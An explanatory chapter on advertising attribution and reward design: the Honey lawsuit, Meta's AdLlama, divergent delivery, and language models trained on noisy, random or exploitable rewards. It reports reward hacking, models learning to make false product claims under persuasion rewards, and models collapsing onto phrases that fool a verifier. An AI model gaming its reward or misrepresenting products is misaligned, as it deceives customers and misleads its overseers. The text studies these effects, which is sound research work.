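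Huang and Berman disagree about the Shapley value largely because they make different assumptions. Huang assumes that publishers have private information and choose who sees the ad, while rival advertisers' behaviour stays fixed. In Berman's 2018 model, publishers know no more than the advertiser, and rivals respond. Berman also assumes that a second ad adds less than the first, but Huang's data show no sign of this. The baseline rate, at which people would buy without seeing an ad, also matters. It was about zero in Huang's data, so the Shapley value had no baseline to subtract. In Berman's 2015 model, too, last-touch credit can remain fairly profitable when the baseline rate is low.

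### Claiming a sale at the checkout

Publishers in these models have to show somebody an ad to get credit, but affiliates can sometimes get it without doing so. An affiliate is a blogger, YouTuber or other promoter who earns a commission when somebody follows their link to a shop and buys something. Clicking the link stores the affiliate's identification code in the person's browser. Under the usual last-click rule, the affiliate whose code was stored most recently before the purchase earns the whole commission. Affiliates can therefore claim sales they did nothing to bring about by storing their own code just before the customer pays, a practice known as cookie stuffing.

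A group of online creators has accused PayPal of doing this through Honey, a browser extension that looks for discount codes and that PayPal bought for $4 billion in 2020. *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss Second Amended Complaint* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, describes the allegations. When a shopper at checkout clicked on Honey's pop-up, the extension allegedly opened a hidden tab for a few seconds and replaced the creator's affiliate code with its own. The creators say that until at least December 2024 this happened even when Honey had found no discount or the shopper had clicked only to dismiss the pop-up.

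Affiliate networks, the companies that connect shops with affiliates, have "stand-down" rules that forbid an extension from trying to replace a code that another affiliate has already earned. The creators suing PayPal allege that it designed Honey to obey these rules only when the extension detected that the user was probably a network's tester or auditor. PPC Land's *Honey loses 7,000 merchants as judge lets creator lawsuit proceed* (2026) lists the signals named in the complaint, including the age of the user's account and whether the browser had visited an affiliate network's own website. If the allegation is true, the networks would have learned little from their tests about how Honey behaved with ordinary shoppers.

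No court has ruled on whether the allegations are true. In November 2025 the judge dismissed an earlier complaint, agreeing with PayPal that the creators' losses were traceable to the last-click system, which PayPal doesn't control. The judge also found that the creators hadn't shown that their contracts entitled them to the commissions. The creators added the contract terms to their complaint, and in June 2026 the judge allowed the case to continue. At that stage a court assumes that the factual allegations are true and asks only whether they would support a claim.

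PayPal told Fortune (2024) that Honey follows industry rules, including last-click credit, and helps shops by reducing abandoned purchases. Some of the sales credited to Honey may therefore be ones the shop would otherwise have lost. A shop could test this with a randomised holdout.

PPC Land reports that three networks penalised Honey in January 2026. Its account relies heavily on a YouTube investigation. One network, Awin, said it had confirmed breaches of its policies. PayPal said that the code responsible predated its purchase of Honey, affected less than 0.1% of Honey's traffic, and no longer had any effect. Another network, Rakuten, expelled Honey but had readmitted it by May. The networks have a conflict of interest because they earn money from the affiliates they police.

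An affiliate can also satisfy a rule that requires it to do something useful by doing very little. In 2025 Google barred extensions in its Chrome browser from claiming commissions without giving users a benefit. According to the YouTube investigation, Honey responded by offering cashback at nearly all its partner shops, much of it between 0.1% and 1% of the purchase.

If the shop recorded every affiliate involved in a sale, Huang's payment rule would make it unprofitable for an extension to replace a creator's code, because neither the extension nor the creator would be paid. But the creator would still lose the commission, and the extension would still earn one whenever a shopper came to the shop without following anyone's link.

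## Meta's AdLlama: a language model trained on clicks

The bidders and publishers discussed so far decided who sees an ad, but a language model can also learn what the ad should say. In 2024 Meta, Facebook's parent company, tested AdLlama, a language model it had trained to write ad text that people click on. The model has 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, who all work or used to work at Meta, describe the training and the test in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

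AdLlama suggests rewrites of ad text on Meta's ad-buying website. An advertiser types a text and picks up to five versions to run, editing them if necessary. To build the earlier models behind this feature, engineers trained Llama 2 Chat, a language model Meta had already released, to imitate good rewrites of existing ads. A larger model wrote these examples, and contractors added more for the second version. This training did not use data on how people responded to the ads.

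### Learning which text draws more clicks

Jiang and colleagues built a reward from clicks on old ads. Many advertisers had written several texts for the same ad, keeping the image, title and target audience the same. Meta knew each text's click rate, the share of showings that led to a click. The researchers kept English texts of 100 to 1,000 characters that Meta had shown at least 2,000 times. From these they made about 7 million pairs, each with two texts for the same ad, and marked the text with the higher click rate as the better one.

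They then trained a reward model, a program that gives each text a score r. The difference between two scores determines the predicted winner:

P(text 1 has the higher click rate) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r1 − r2))

Two texts with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning, and a text that scores one point higher than the other has a 73% chance. Training adjusts the scores to make the observed winners as probable as possible.

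Jiang and colleagues also tried a reward model that predicted the click rate itself, but it was worse at ranking similar texts, probably because click rates depend heavily on things other than the text. Ads for houses and restaurants get very different click rates, so a model can predict them fairly well from the industry alone, but that doesn't help anyone write a better restaurant ad. Within a pair, the industry and the image are the same, so their effects cancel out, as the baseline rate did when the reward counted every conversion.

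The reward model picked the winner in about 57% of pairs it hadn't been trained on, compared with 50% for guessing. Noise in the marks limits how high this score can go. Suppose two texts have true click rates of 3.1% and 3.3%, and Meta shows each 2,000 times. They get 62 and 66 clicks on average, each give or take about 8. The worse text comes out ahead more than a third of the time, so even a model that always picked the better text would agree with the marks in only about 64% of such pairs. Like a verifier's random errors, these wrong marks slow learning without favouring any particular wording.

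Chen, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization*, measured the effect of this noise at the Chinese shopping company Alibaba. They trained a model on pairs of product titles and tested it on pairs with a lot of traffic. The model favoured the better title 52.3% of the time after training on products with at most 100 page views, and 57.6% of the time after training on products with more than 500. The researchers then ran every comparison twice, on separate traffic, and halved the weight of pairs whose winner changed. With this change, the model's titles beat the human-written ones for 58.5% of products, up from 56.0%.

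### Training against the reward model

In the last step, the language model writes a text y for an ad x, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring texts more likely. The algorithm maximises the average of

r(x, y) − β·KL − α·length(y)

KL measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, usually the one training started from. The last term counteracts the model's tendency to write longer and longer texts. The constants β and α set the strength of the two penalties.

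The score rose reliably during training, but the texts eventually became repetitive or irrelevant. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to reward hacking, in which the model exploits the reward model's mistakes. To address it, they saved versions of the model during training and chose one using a second reward model, trained on different data, and a small number of human judgements. The second reward model can reveal errors specific to the first, but both learned from clicks, so neither can identify texts that attract clicks without producing sales.

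AdLlama learned only from past ads. Meta did not feed the clicks on AdLlama's texts back into training, so nobody corrected the reward model when it scored a new style of writing wrongly.

### The live test

From 16 February to 25 April 2024, Meta randomly assigned 34,849 American advertisers to either AdLlama or the second imitation model. The advertisers created about 640,000 ad variations. For each advertiser, the researchers counted showings and clicks on Facebook's mobile feed for all new ads that asked people to do something, such as visit a website or buy a product. The counts included ads whose text the advertiser had written without the model's help, so the test measured the effect of offering AdLlama to an advertiser.

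AdLlama raised the click rate by 6.7%, from about 3.1% to 3.3% of showings. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from 0.7% to 13%, so the true gain could be very small or about twice the estimate. The 6.7% estimate is adjusted for differences between advertisers, such as their earlier click rates. Dividing each group's clicks by its showings gives 3.04% and 3.44%, a rise of 13%.

Advertisers with AdLlama created no more ads than the others, and Meta showed their ads about as often. But they ran more versions of those ads, 19.9 per advertiser compared with 16.8. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that advertisers liked the suggestions. Meta's system favours the versions that perform best, so some of the additional clicks in the main result may have come from giving it more versions to choose from.

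The test is good evidence that AdLlama led to more clicks. Jiang and colleagues also call the result a substantial improvement in advertisers' return on investment, but they did not measure purchases or profit. They also had no holdout group that saw no ads, which they would have needed to measure how many sales the ads caused.

### Why Meta used clicks

Jiang and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they use clicks as a proxy for purchases because purchases are so rare that the purchase rate is far noisier. Under the formula from the Yahoo experiments, detecting a 6.7% improvement in a click rate of 3.1% at three standard errors takes about 125,000 showings of each text. If one click in 50 leads to a purchase, detecting the same relative improvement in purchases takes about 6.5 million showings. Clicks also arrive almost at once, while a buyer may take weeks to decide.

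A click also has no baseline rate, since nobody can click on an ad that isn't there. The trouble is that clicks differ in value. If an ad works only through the people who click on it, then

sales caused = clicks × sales caused per click

A 6.3% fall in the sales caused per click would cancel out a 6.7% rise in clicks. New ad text could cause such a fall by attracting curious people who never buy, or regular customers who would have bought anyway.

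The experiments at eBay and Google suggest that differences of this size are realistic. eBay lost clicks but hardly any sales when it stopped its search ads, and in the pooled Google experiments conversions rose only about half as much as visits. The Google result also suggests that extra visits usually bring some extra conversions. But neither study compared two texts for the same ad, and a text that attracts new customers could make the average click more valuable.

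### Divergent delivery

Comparing click rates can also be misleading about the texts themselves. Braun and Schwartz (2024), in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*, examine the A/B tests that platforms offer advertisers. The platform randomly decides which of two ads each user is eligible to see, but its delivery algorithm then shows each ad to the eligible users who are likely to respond to it. Like the shoe and turtle ads, the two ads therefore reach different kinds of people, a problem known as divergent delivery. If one ad gets more clicks, the advertiser can't tell whether its text was better or whether its audience would have clicked more on either ad.

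Divergent delivery can even reverse the result. Braun and Schwartz imagine an audience of "Poets" and "Quants" and two ads, one focused on words and the other on numbers. The table shows each ad's lift in conversions per 100 people.

| | Lift among Poets | Lift among Quants | Quants in the ad's audience | Measured lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words ad | 12 | 31 | 42% | 20 |
| Numbers ad | 8 | 29 | 74% | 24 |

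The words ad works better on both groups, but the numbers ad appears to win because the platform shows it mostly to Quants, who respond more to either ad. A separate holdout for each ad gives the correct lift for the people that ad reached, but the two lifts still can't be compared directly because the ads reached different people.

Braun and Schwartz observed divergent delivery in 2018, when they tested job ads for the city of Detroit on Facebook. The audience was 52.2% female for ads that pictured mostly women and 47.4% female for ads with a male patrol officer in the foreground. Wording made less difference, with an audience that was 50.3% female for emotional text and 49.2% for more rational text. But sex is one of the few characteristics that Facebook reports to advertisers, and the audiences may have differed more in characteristics it doesn't report.

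Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025) could check this in *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* because four of the five work for Meta, one part-time, and they had access to 72 numbers that Meta uses to summarise each user for ad delivery, as well as ordinary characteristics such as age. Across 181,890 A/B tests, the two audiences differed by more than a fifth of a standard deviation in 22% of comparisons. In tests that compared an ad with a holdout, they differed by that much in only 0.16%.

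Many advertisers had given their two ads different goals or budgets, which would explain part of the imbalance. But in tests where both ads had the same goal, target audience, budget and bid settings, differences of that size remained in 14.4% of comparisons when the advertiser wanted conversions, and in about 5% when it mainly wanted people to see the ad. Burtch and colleagues found little or no imbalance in 20 tests with much stricter settings, in which each person saw the ad about once.

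Burtch and colleagues argue that divergent delivery is useful to an advertiser who only wants to know which ad will perform better in practice, because the platform will also choose the audience when the ad runs. The same argument applies to AdLlama if the aim is clicks. If the aim is lift, the reward can be misleading, because a text can earn a high reward by leading the delivery algorithm to show it to people who click on everything or to regular customers.

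AdLlama's training data only partly guard against this. The two texts in a pair had the same image and targeting settings, and Jiang and colleagues conclude that any difference in click rate comes from the text. But the data came from a Meta tool that, by their description, "automatically tests and optimizes" the versions to find the most engaging one. They don't say that viewers were assigned to texts at random. At Alibaba, Chen and colleagues showed a product's competing titles with equal probability in their first test, which offers better protection.

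Random assignment made the two groups of advertisers in the live test comparable, but Meta's algorithm still chose who saw their ads. Part of the 6.7% could therefore come from a change in the audience, and Jiang and colleagues do not compare the audiences.

### Putting conversions in the reward

*RELATE* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the Chinese search company Baidu that trains an 8-billion-parameter language model to write search ads. The reward combines scores for quality and variety with a separate model's prediction of the probability that someone who sees the ad will click on it and then convert. The quality scores cover length, format, and whether the text is correct, relevant to the product and free of misleading claims.

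In a live test, the model trained with reinforcement learning raised the rate of clicking and then converting by 9.19% over an older Baidu model trained on ads with high click rates. A model that had only learned to imitate successful ads raised it by 5.25%, so reinforcement learning accounts for less than half of the improvement. Wang and colleagues call the result statistically significant but give neither the size of the test nor a margin of error.

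They also added the parts of the reward one at a time, which shows how the model behaves with only some of them. The table gives the results after 150 training steps.

| Parts of the reward | Predicted rate of clicking and converting | Variety | Correctness, relevance and compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length and format only | 0.128% | 0.478 | 0.881 |
| Predicted conversions added | 0.450% | 0.211 | 0.658 |
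| All parts, with penalties for specific words | 0.203% | 0.965 | 0.939 |

When the reward included predicted conversions but no score for correctness, the predicted conversion rate more than tripled, but the texts became more repetitive and less accurate or relevant. The full reward corrected this but removed about three quarters of the predicted gain. Some of that gain may never have been real, because the model was learning to raise a predictor's estimates and nobody showed these intermediate versions to customers.

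Conversions are closer than clicks to what an advertiser wants, but they also depend on how likely people were to convert without the ad. A text that attracts regular customers scores better on conversions than one that attracts hesitant newcomers, whereas a reward based on clicks counts a click from either group the same. Without a holdout group, Baidu's test can't show how many of the conversions the ads caused.

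### Models that compete for simulated customers

A reward for persuading people may also favour false claims. El and Zou (2025) tested this in *Moloch's Bargain* with two open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, each with about 8 billion parameters. For each of 1,024 electronic products, a model wrote two sales pitches from the Amazon description, and 20 simulated customers chose between them. GPT-4o mini played all the customers, using a different personality description for each.

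El and Zou used two training methods. One trained the model to imitate the pitch most customers had chosen, and the other also trained it to predict the customers' comments on both pitches. They then compared the trained models with the untrained versions on another 1,024 products. The models had instructions to be truthful, and El and Zou had a larger OpenAI model check each pitch for claims that misrepresented the product.

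| Model and training | Customers who preferred the trained model's pitch | Misrepresentation before training | Misrepresentation after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, winning pitches | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Llama, pitches and comments | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Qwen, winning pitches | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Qwen, pitches and comments | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |

In one case, the trained model described a watch case as made of soft silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone.

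*Moloch's Bargain* reports in its summary that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. These two numbers come from different training methods. The 14.0% is the relative increase from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more pitches out of 1,024, which could easily be chance. The checking model scored every pitch three times, and in two of those rounds the trained and untrained models had the same rate.

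Qwen's misrepresentation rate rose by a larger proportion, but customers barely preferred its new pitches, so the false claims didn't noticeably help it sell. When El and Zou repeated the experiment with customers defined by age, income and similar traits, misrepresentation again increased in all four cases, with the clearest increase for Llama, from 2.44% to 3.58%. The increase in all eight comparisons suggests a small but real effect, although the comparisons aren't independent because the two training methods share a starting point. In a similar task with social media posts, disinformation nearly tripled for Qwen but fell by more than a quarter for Llama.

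The gain in persuasiveness carried over to human raters. El and Zou showed them pairs of texts by Llama, one written before training with comments and one after, and asked which would make them more likely to buy. The raters chose the trained model's text in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), but they weren't spending any money. El and Zou note that real customers can also draw on outside knowledge and punish a model's invented claims, which might discourage it from making them.

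Meta's reward model did not separately score whether a text was true, and Jiang and colleagues did not report how often AdLlama's texts were false. The main safeguard was that advertisers had to approve every text before it ran. An advertiser would probably notice if a text named the wrong material for a watch case, but may be less inclined to reject a flattering exaggeration.

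## Language models trained on random or mistaken rewards

Meta had to reward AdLlama for clicks because purchases were too rare. In mathematics and programming, the reward can be closer to what the designers want, because a verifier can compare a final answer with an answer key or run a program on test cases. Developers of most openly available reasoning models now train them this way. But verifiers make mistakes. In 2025, researchers also found that one model improved almost as much when coin flips, rather than a verifier, decided its rewards.

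### How GRPO turns marks into updates

The usual training algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to one question, and the verifier marks each of them, usually 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The algorithm then compares each mark with the rest of the group:

advantage = (mark − group's average mark) / standard deviation of the group's marks

Finally, it makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. Because all the answers in a group are to the same question, its difficulty cancels out.

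Suppose the model writes four answers, of which A and B are right and C and D are wrong. A perfect verifier gives A and B an advantage of +1 and C and D an advantage of −1. If coin flips decide the marks instead, there are 16 equally likely patterns, including these:

| Marks for A, B, C, D | Advantage of A | Advantage of B | Advantage of C | Advantage of D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 1, 0 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
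| 0, 1, 0, 1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| 0, 1, 1, 1 | −1.73 | +0.58 | +0.58 | +0.58 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model changes in 14 of the 16 cases, and the average size of an advantage is 0.81, so a random update is nearly as large as a real one. But every pattern is as likely as its opposite, so each answer's advantages add up to zero over all 16, whether the answer is right or wrong. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) prove this for groups of any size in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. Coin flips should therefore move the model at random, without favouring right answers.

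### A random reward that worked

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an Alibaba model specialised for mathematics, under several reward rules. They tested the results on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, of which the model solved 49.4% before training.

| Which answers earned a mark of 1 | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| Right answers | 29.1 points |
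| Answers that matched the untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 points |
| Answers that matched a label chosen for being wrong | 24.1 points |
| Half of all answers, at random | 21.4 points |
| Any answer with a result in the required box | 13.8 points |

With random marks, Llama models and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo2 models gained little or got worse. OLMo2 improved substantially only with true marks. On the 2024 edition of AIME, a harder mathematics competition, random marks raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 10.2 points and true marks by 15.3. But on the 2025 edition, whose questions are newer than the models' training data, true marks had a clear advantage, and the random, wrong-label and format rewards changed scores by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

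### Clipping and old habits

Shao and colleagues suggest that the gain comes from a part of GRPO called clipping. GRPO often makes several updates from one batch of answers. To keep the model from changing too fast, clipping stops raising the probability of a token (a word or part of a word) once it has risen by a set fraction, here 20%. A token with a probability of 50% can rise to 60%, but one at 1% can rise only to 1.2%. Clipping may therefore favour whatever the model already tends to write, even if the rewards are random.

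Before training on random rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, a useful habit that clipping could strengthen. It couldn't run the code and had to guess the output, but it got 60.9% of these answers right, compared with 28.0% of answers without code. The training raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, the increase would have added about 10 percentage points to overall accuracy, roughly half of the total gain.

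Shao and colleagues also raised the model's score by 15 points without any training, by making it begin each answer with "Let's solve this using Python." The same opening lowered a Llama model's score by 21.6 points. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up by the same team, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 19.4 points higher with an irrelevant prompt than with its default prompt. The model could evidently already solve many of the problems it failed in the initial test.

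When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, random rewards no longer produced a reliable gain, and some runs got worse. But Chen and colleagues, using the same model, found that accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. They also found that clipping affected only about one token in a thousand, and calculated that the ordinary random updates were at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping.

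That ratio doesn't rule out clipping, because random updates tend to cancel, so their total over n steps grows roughly with √n, while the total effect of a steady bias grows with n. A bias one seventeenth as large as the random updates would catch up after 17², or about 290, steps, and Shao and colleagues trained for 300. Chen and colleagues' experiments are better evidence against the clipping explanation than their bound is. In the 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues still attribute the gain to clipping, but warn that such gains may not reflect a real improvement in ability.

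### Remembered problems and stronger models

The model may also have seen the test problems before. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment in which researchers gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of the problems, while Llama3.1-8B did so for only 3.8%. On a test whose problems the models had not seen, only correct rewards produced stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that training on uninformative rewards makes Qwen2.5 retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning. This would also explain the small gains on AIME 2025.

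Chen and colleagues think the effect of random rewards depends on how strong the model is on the questions it trains on. They trained a Llama model that had already been trained on the answers of a stronger reasoning model. Without clipping, random rewards raised its MATH-500 score from 65.6% to 76.6% in 100 steps, before training became unstable and the score dropped. It also improved with clipping. A smaller Qwen2.5-Math model, which may have seen the test problems, gained less. This smaller gain is evidence that leaked problems aren't enough to produce the effect, but it doesn't show that they are unnecessary, because the Llama's base model and teacher also showed signs of having seen MATH-500.

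Their theoretical argument is weaker. They define the damage from random marks as the total advantage that right answers would have received from a perfect verifier, minus what they actually receive. If c of the G answers in a group are right, the expected damage is

c·(G − c) / G

With 16 answers, the formula gives 4 if half are right and 1.75 if 14 are right, so a strong model is damaged less. But a perfect verifier would have given the right answers exactly this amount. Random marks give them nothing on average in either case, so the strong model loses less only because the verifier would have given it less. The argument may help explain why strong models have steadier training runs, but not why they improve.

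Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, separated the effect of the model from the effect of the answers it was trained on. They used two versions of OLMo-2, one from the end of its general training and one from shortly after it began training on more selective material. Each version wrote answers to newly generated arithmetic problems. The researchers then trained both versions on the same answers with the same random marks, running each combination of model and answers 16 times.

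| Who wrote the answers | Who trained on them | Accuracy before | Average gain | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Earlier version | 2.5% | 0.6 points | 9.5% |
| Earlier version | Later version | 13.5% | 4.5 points | 80.0% |
| Later version | Earlier version | 2.5% | 2.9 points | 14.0% |
| Later version | Later version | 13.5% | 13.7 points | 57.0% |

The later version gained more from the same answers and marks, so the quality of the answers can't be the whole explanation. Leaked test problems can't fully explain it either, because the problems were new, though the later version's training may have included similar ones. Mao and colleagues conclude that random updates can bring out skills that a model has but doesn't reliably use. When they replaced the questions with random tokens but still asked the model to solve a mathematics problem, one training run raised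 accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without that instruction, accuracy never rose above 23%.

The 80% result is far from typical, since the average gain in its group was 4.5 points. Finding the best run requires testing on problems with known answers, which supplies the information about correctness that the rewards lacked. It is similar to an advertiser keeping the best of ten campaigns, which mostly selects favourable noise. Selection doesn't explain the average gains. Updates that cancel out on average may still change average accuracy, because accuracy doesn't change in proportion to them. For example, a model that starts at 13.5% can lose at most 13.5 points but can gain far more.

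Gupta and Joshi consider the question open. Of the 46 studies in their survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model. The question matters to anyone testing a new reward, because an improvement after training doesn't show that the reward contained information. A second training run with rewards assigned by coin flip could serve as a control, like the holdout group in an advertising experiment.

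### When a faulty verifier still teaches the right thing

Most real verifiers are somewhere between perfect and random. Rad and colleagues show mathematically why the direction of GRPO training depends on J = 1 − a − b, where a is the fraction of wrong answers that the verifier passes and b is the fraction of right answers that it fails. J equals the verifier's true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate.

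Suppose the model answers a question wrongly with probability p. The average mark m and the standard deviation s are

m = (1 − p)·(1 − b) + p·a

s = √(m·(1 − m))

In a large group, a right answer's average advantage is (1 − b − m) / s, which simplifies to p·J/s. A wrong answer's is (a − m) / s, or −(1 − p)·J/s. The gap between them is J/s. If the updates are small, the probability of a wrong answer then changes at the rate

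dp/dt = −η · (J/s) · [p·(1 − p)]²

where η is the size of the training steps. Everything on the right except J is positive as long as the model is sometimes right and sometimes wrong. Wrong answers therefore become rarer if J is positive and more common if J is negative. At zero, there is no systematic change. The last factor also shows that a model that never produces a right answer can't learn to do so, since there is nothing to make more likely.

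If a verifier passes 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, J is 0.7. For a model that is right half the time, the average mark is then 0.55 and the standard deviation about 0.50. Right answers have an average advantage of (0.9 − 0.55) / 0.50, or about +0.7, and wrong ones about −0.7. With a perfect verifier these would be +1 and −1, so the model learns about 70% as fast as it would with a perfect one. If the verifier instead passed 50% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, J would be −0.1. The average advantages would be −0.1 for right answers and +0.1 for wrong ones, so training would slowly make the model worse.

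Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs and flipped the verifier's marks at chosen rates. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of 594 new problems on the first attempt.

| J | Wrong answers passed | Right answers failed | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
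| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The direction changes at J = 0, as the formula predicts, but the collapse at J = −0.1 is much faster than expected for a value so close to zero. Rad and colleagues suspect that the failing model wrote longer answers. Their software cut these off and scored them zero even if they were right, which may have lowered J further.

The two rows with a J of 0.3 differ because J is divided by s. At the model's initial accuracy of 12.8%, the formula gives a gap between right and wrong answers of about 1.6 if the verifier's only mistake is to fail right answers, and about 0.7 if its only mistake is to pass wrong ones. The second gap is smaller because, at that accuracy, a verifier that passes 70% of wrong answers passes far more wrong answers than right ones.

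In the idealised model, any positive J eventually leads to the same accuracy as a perfect verifier. If the designers add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, as Meta did for AdLlama, training instead settles at a mixture of right and wrong answers that depends on J. The formula describes only the average effect of the marks. Coin flips, which have a J of zero, raised Qwen2.5-3B's score by 0.6 points here, but rewards with the same J raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points.

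### Wrong labels and flipped marks

In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) checked the labels that Shao and colleagues had used as wrong ones. About 16% were right, often because a problem had several valid answers or the checking program didn't recognise an equivalent one. Zhu and Kang removed these and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B only on the labels that were wrong. It scored 8.5 to 10 points lower on three sets of tests than after training on clean labels, and about the same or worse than after training with rewards for format alone. Training on random numbers as labels left the model worse than before training.

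In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on short programming problems. With a set probability, they reversed the test results of every answer in a group at once. The model trained without reversals passed 89.0% of tests on new problems. Reversing up to 20% of groups lowered this score by less than 1 point and reversing 30% lowered it by 2 points, but performance dropped substantially at 40%. The experiment used only 90 test problems, and at 20% the confidence interval extends from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

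Reversing all the marks in a group reverses every advantage. If this happens with probability f, the expected update is (1 − f) − f = 1 − 2f times the correct one. At f = 20%, the expected update is 60% of the correct one, and because the reversals are random each time a question comes up, correct marks outnumber reversed ones in the long run. If a question's label is wrong, however, the verifier fails every right answer and passes the wrong answers that match the label every time the question comes up, so J stays negative for that question.

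Zhu and Kang's wrong labels were mistakes the model already tended to make, so they were easy to learn. Its average reward was 149% higher on these labels than on clean ones. Although trained on wrong answers, the model solved more problems on the first attempt than it had before this training. Practice in the required format may explain the improvement, since rewarding correct format alone had a similar effect. With several attempts per problem, however, the model solved fewer problems than it had before this training.

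The amount of error explains much of the remaining disagreement. Zhu and Kang's main result comes from labels that were all wrong. When only 10% were wrong, their model lost 1.5 points, about as much as Plesner and colleagues' model lost when they reversed a quarter of the groups. Plesner and colleagues also found exceptions to the claim in their title. Reversing the marks on 10% of individual answers lowered the best score from 90.0% to 86.4%. When a small language model judged the answers in place of the tests, the best score was 70.4%, compared with 87.1% for a larger judge, though each judge had only one training run.

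Reversing individual marks may do more harm than reversing all the marks in a group, because GRPO scores each answer relative to the others in its group. If all eight answers in a group are right, reversing every mark leaves their rewards equal, and the model doesn't change. Reversing one mark gives that answer an advantage of −2.65 and the other seven +0.38 each, so a group that should produce no update produces a large random one.

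Zhu and Kang object that random reversals are unrealistic, because most verifiers follow fixed rules and repeat their mistakes. They found errors in 62% of 600 examples from a popular dataset for translating questions into database queries. Models trained on the original examples scored 5 to 12 points lower than models trained on the corrected ones. Models also differ in how well they tolerate random errors. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the marks on 30% of questions were reversed, although J was still 0.4.

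### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

The lasting damage from a systematic reward error depends on whether the model can exploit it. Egashira and colleagues tested this in controlled experiments on arithmetic problems, which Gupta and Joshi describe. With an accurate verifier, the model learned to solve 85.6% of the problems. When the verifier also passed any answer containing the word "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%. When it instead passed any answer that opened with "Certainly", accuracy stopped rising at 64.3%. A trigger word that worked only half the time did no such damage, because correct answers still earned reward more reliably. The drop in accuracy depended on how much a trigger raised an answer's reward and how often the model used it at the start of training.

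J can be high before such a collapse because it is averaged over the answers the model currently writes. Suppose a verifier passes 90% of right answers, every wrong answer that contains a certain phrase, and no other wrong answers. If 1% of wrong answers contain the phrase, J is 0.9 − 0.01, or 0.89. But a wrong answer with the phrase is more likely to pass than a right answer. Once all of the model's wrong answers contain the phrase, J is 0.9 − 1, or −0.1.

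Language models used as verifiers make errors of this kind. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, the judge tended to approve answers that opened as if they were about to reason, and 94% of the trained model's outputs became just "Thought Process:". With another judge, five of ten training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty answers. Wrongly rejecting answers can also teach a model odd habits, as when one model learned to reply in Chinese because the verifier rejected answers in English.

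Rule-based checkers are usually safer than language-model judges, though they also have loopholes. On MATH-500, one such checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, so its J (the share of right answers accepted minus the share of wrong answers accepted) was about 0.90. A language-model judge rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, for a J of about 0.50. The judge's lower J would matter less if its errors were random.

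An accurate checker can limit the damage if designers can use it often. Egashira and colleagues found that using one on every tenth training step was enough to turn a permanent plateau into a delay. Preventing a collapse required an accurate check on every second step, and even then the model kept writing the trigger.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) explains theoretically why the starting model matters so much. They prove that if a model is sufficiently unlikely to produce an output, mistaken rewards for that output have almost no effect over a limited period of training. Some errors even help, because when a mediocre answer is much more common than the best one, rewarding it accurately can keep the model stuck there for a long time, while rewarding it too little steers the model away. For example, a programming model that often passes half the tests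 could learn more slowly if it earns half marks for doing so.

### A purchase as a verdict on an ad

None of these studies applies J to advertising, but a rough calculation shows how little a purchase reveals about an ad. Lewis and Rao's example of an ad that just pays for itself converts one person in 6,000. Treat showing this ad as the right answer, withholding it as the wrong one, and a purchase as a passing mark. The right answer passes with probability p0 + t and the wrong one with probability p0, so

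J = (p0 + t) − p0 = t = 1/6,000 ≈ 0.00017

The verifier in the worked example had a J of 0.7, about 4,200 times the ad's. The data needed to detect a difference grow roughly as 1/J², so the ad would need about 18 million times as much data if purchases and marks varied equally. Purchases are rare and vary less than marks, which narrows the gap. With a baseline purchase rate of 1%, detecting the ad's effect at three standard errors takes about 6.5 million people in each group. The same formula gives about five right and five wrong answers for the verifier, so the ad still needs more than a million times as much data.

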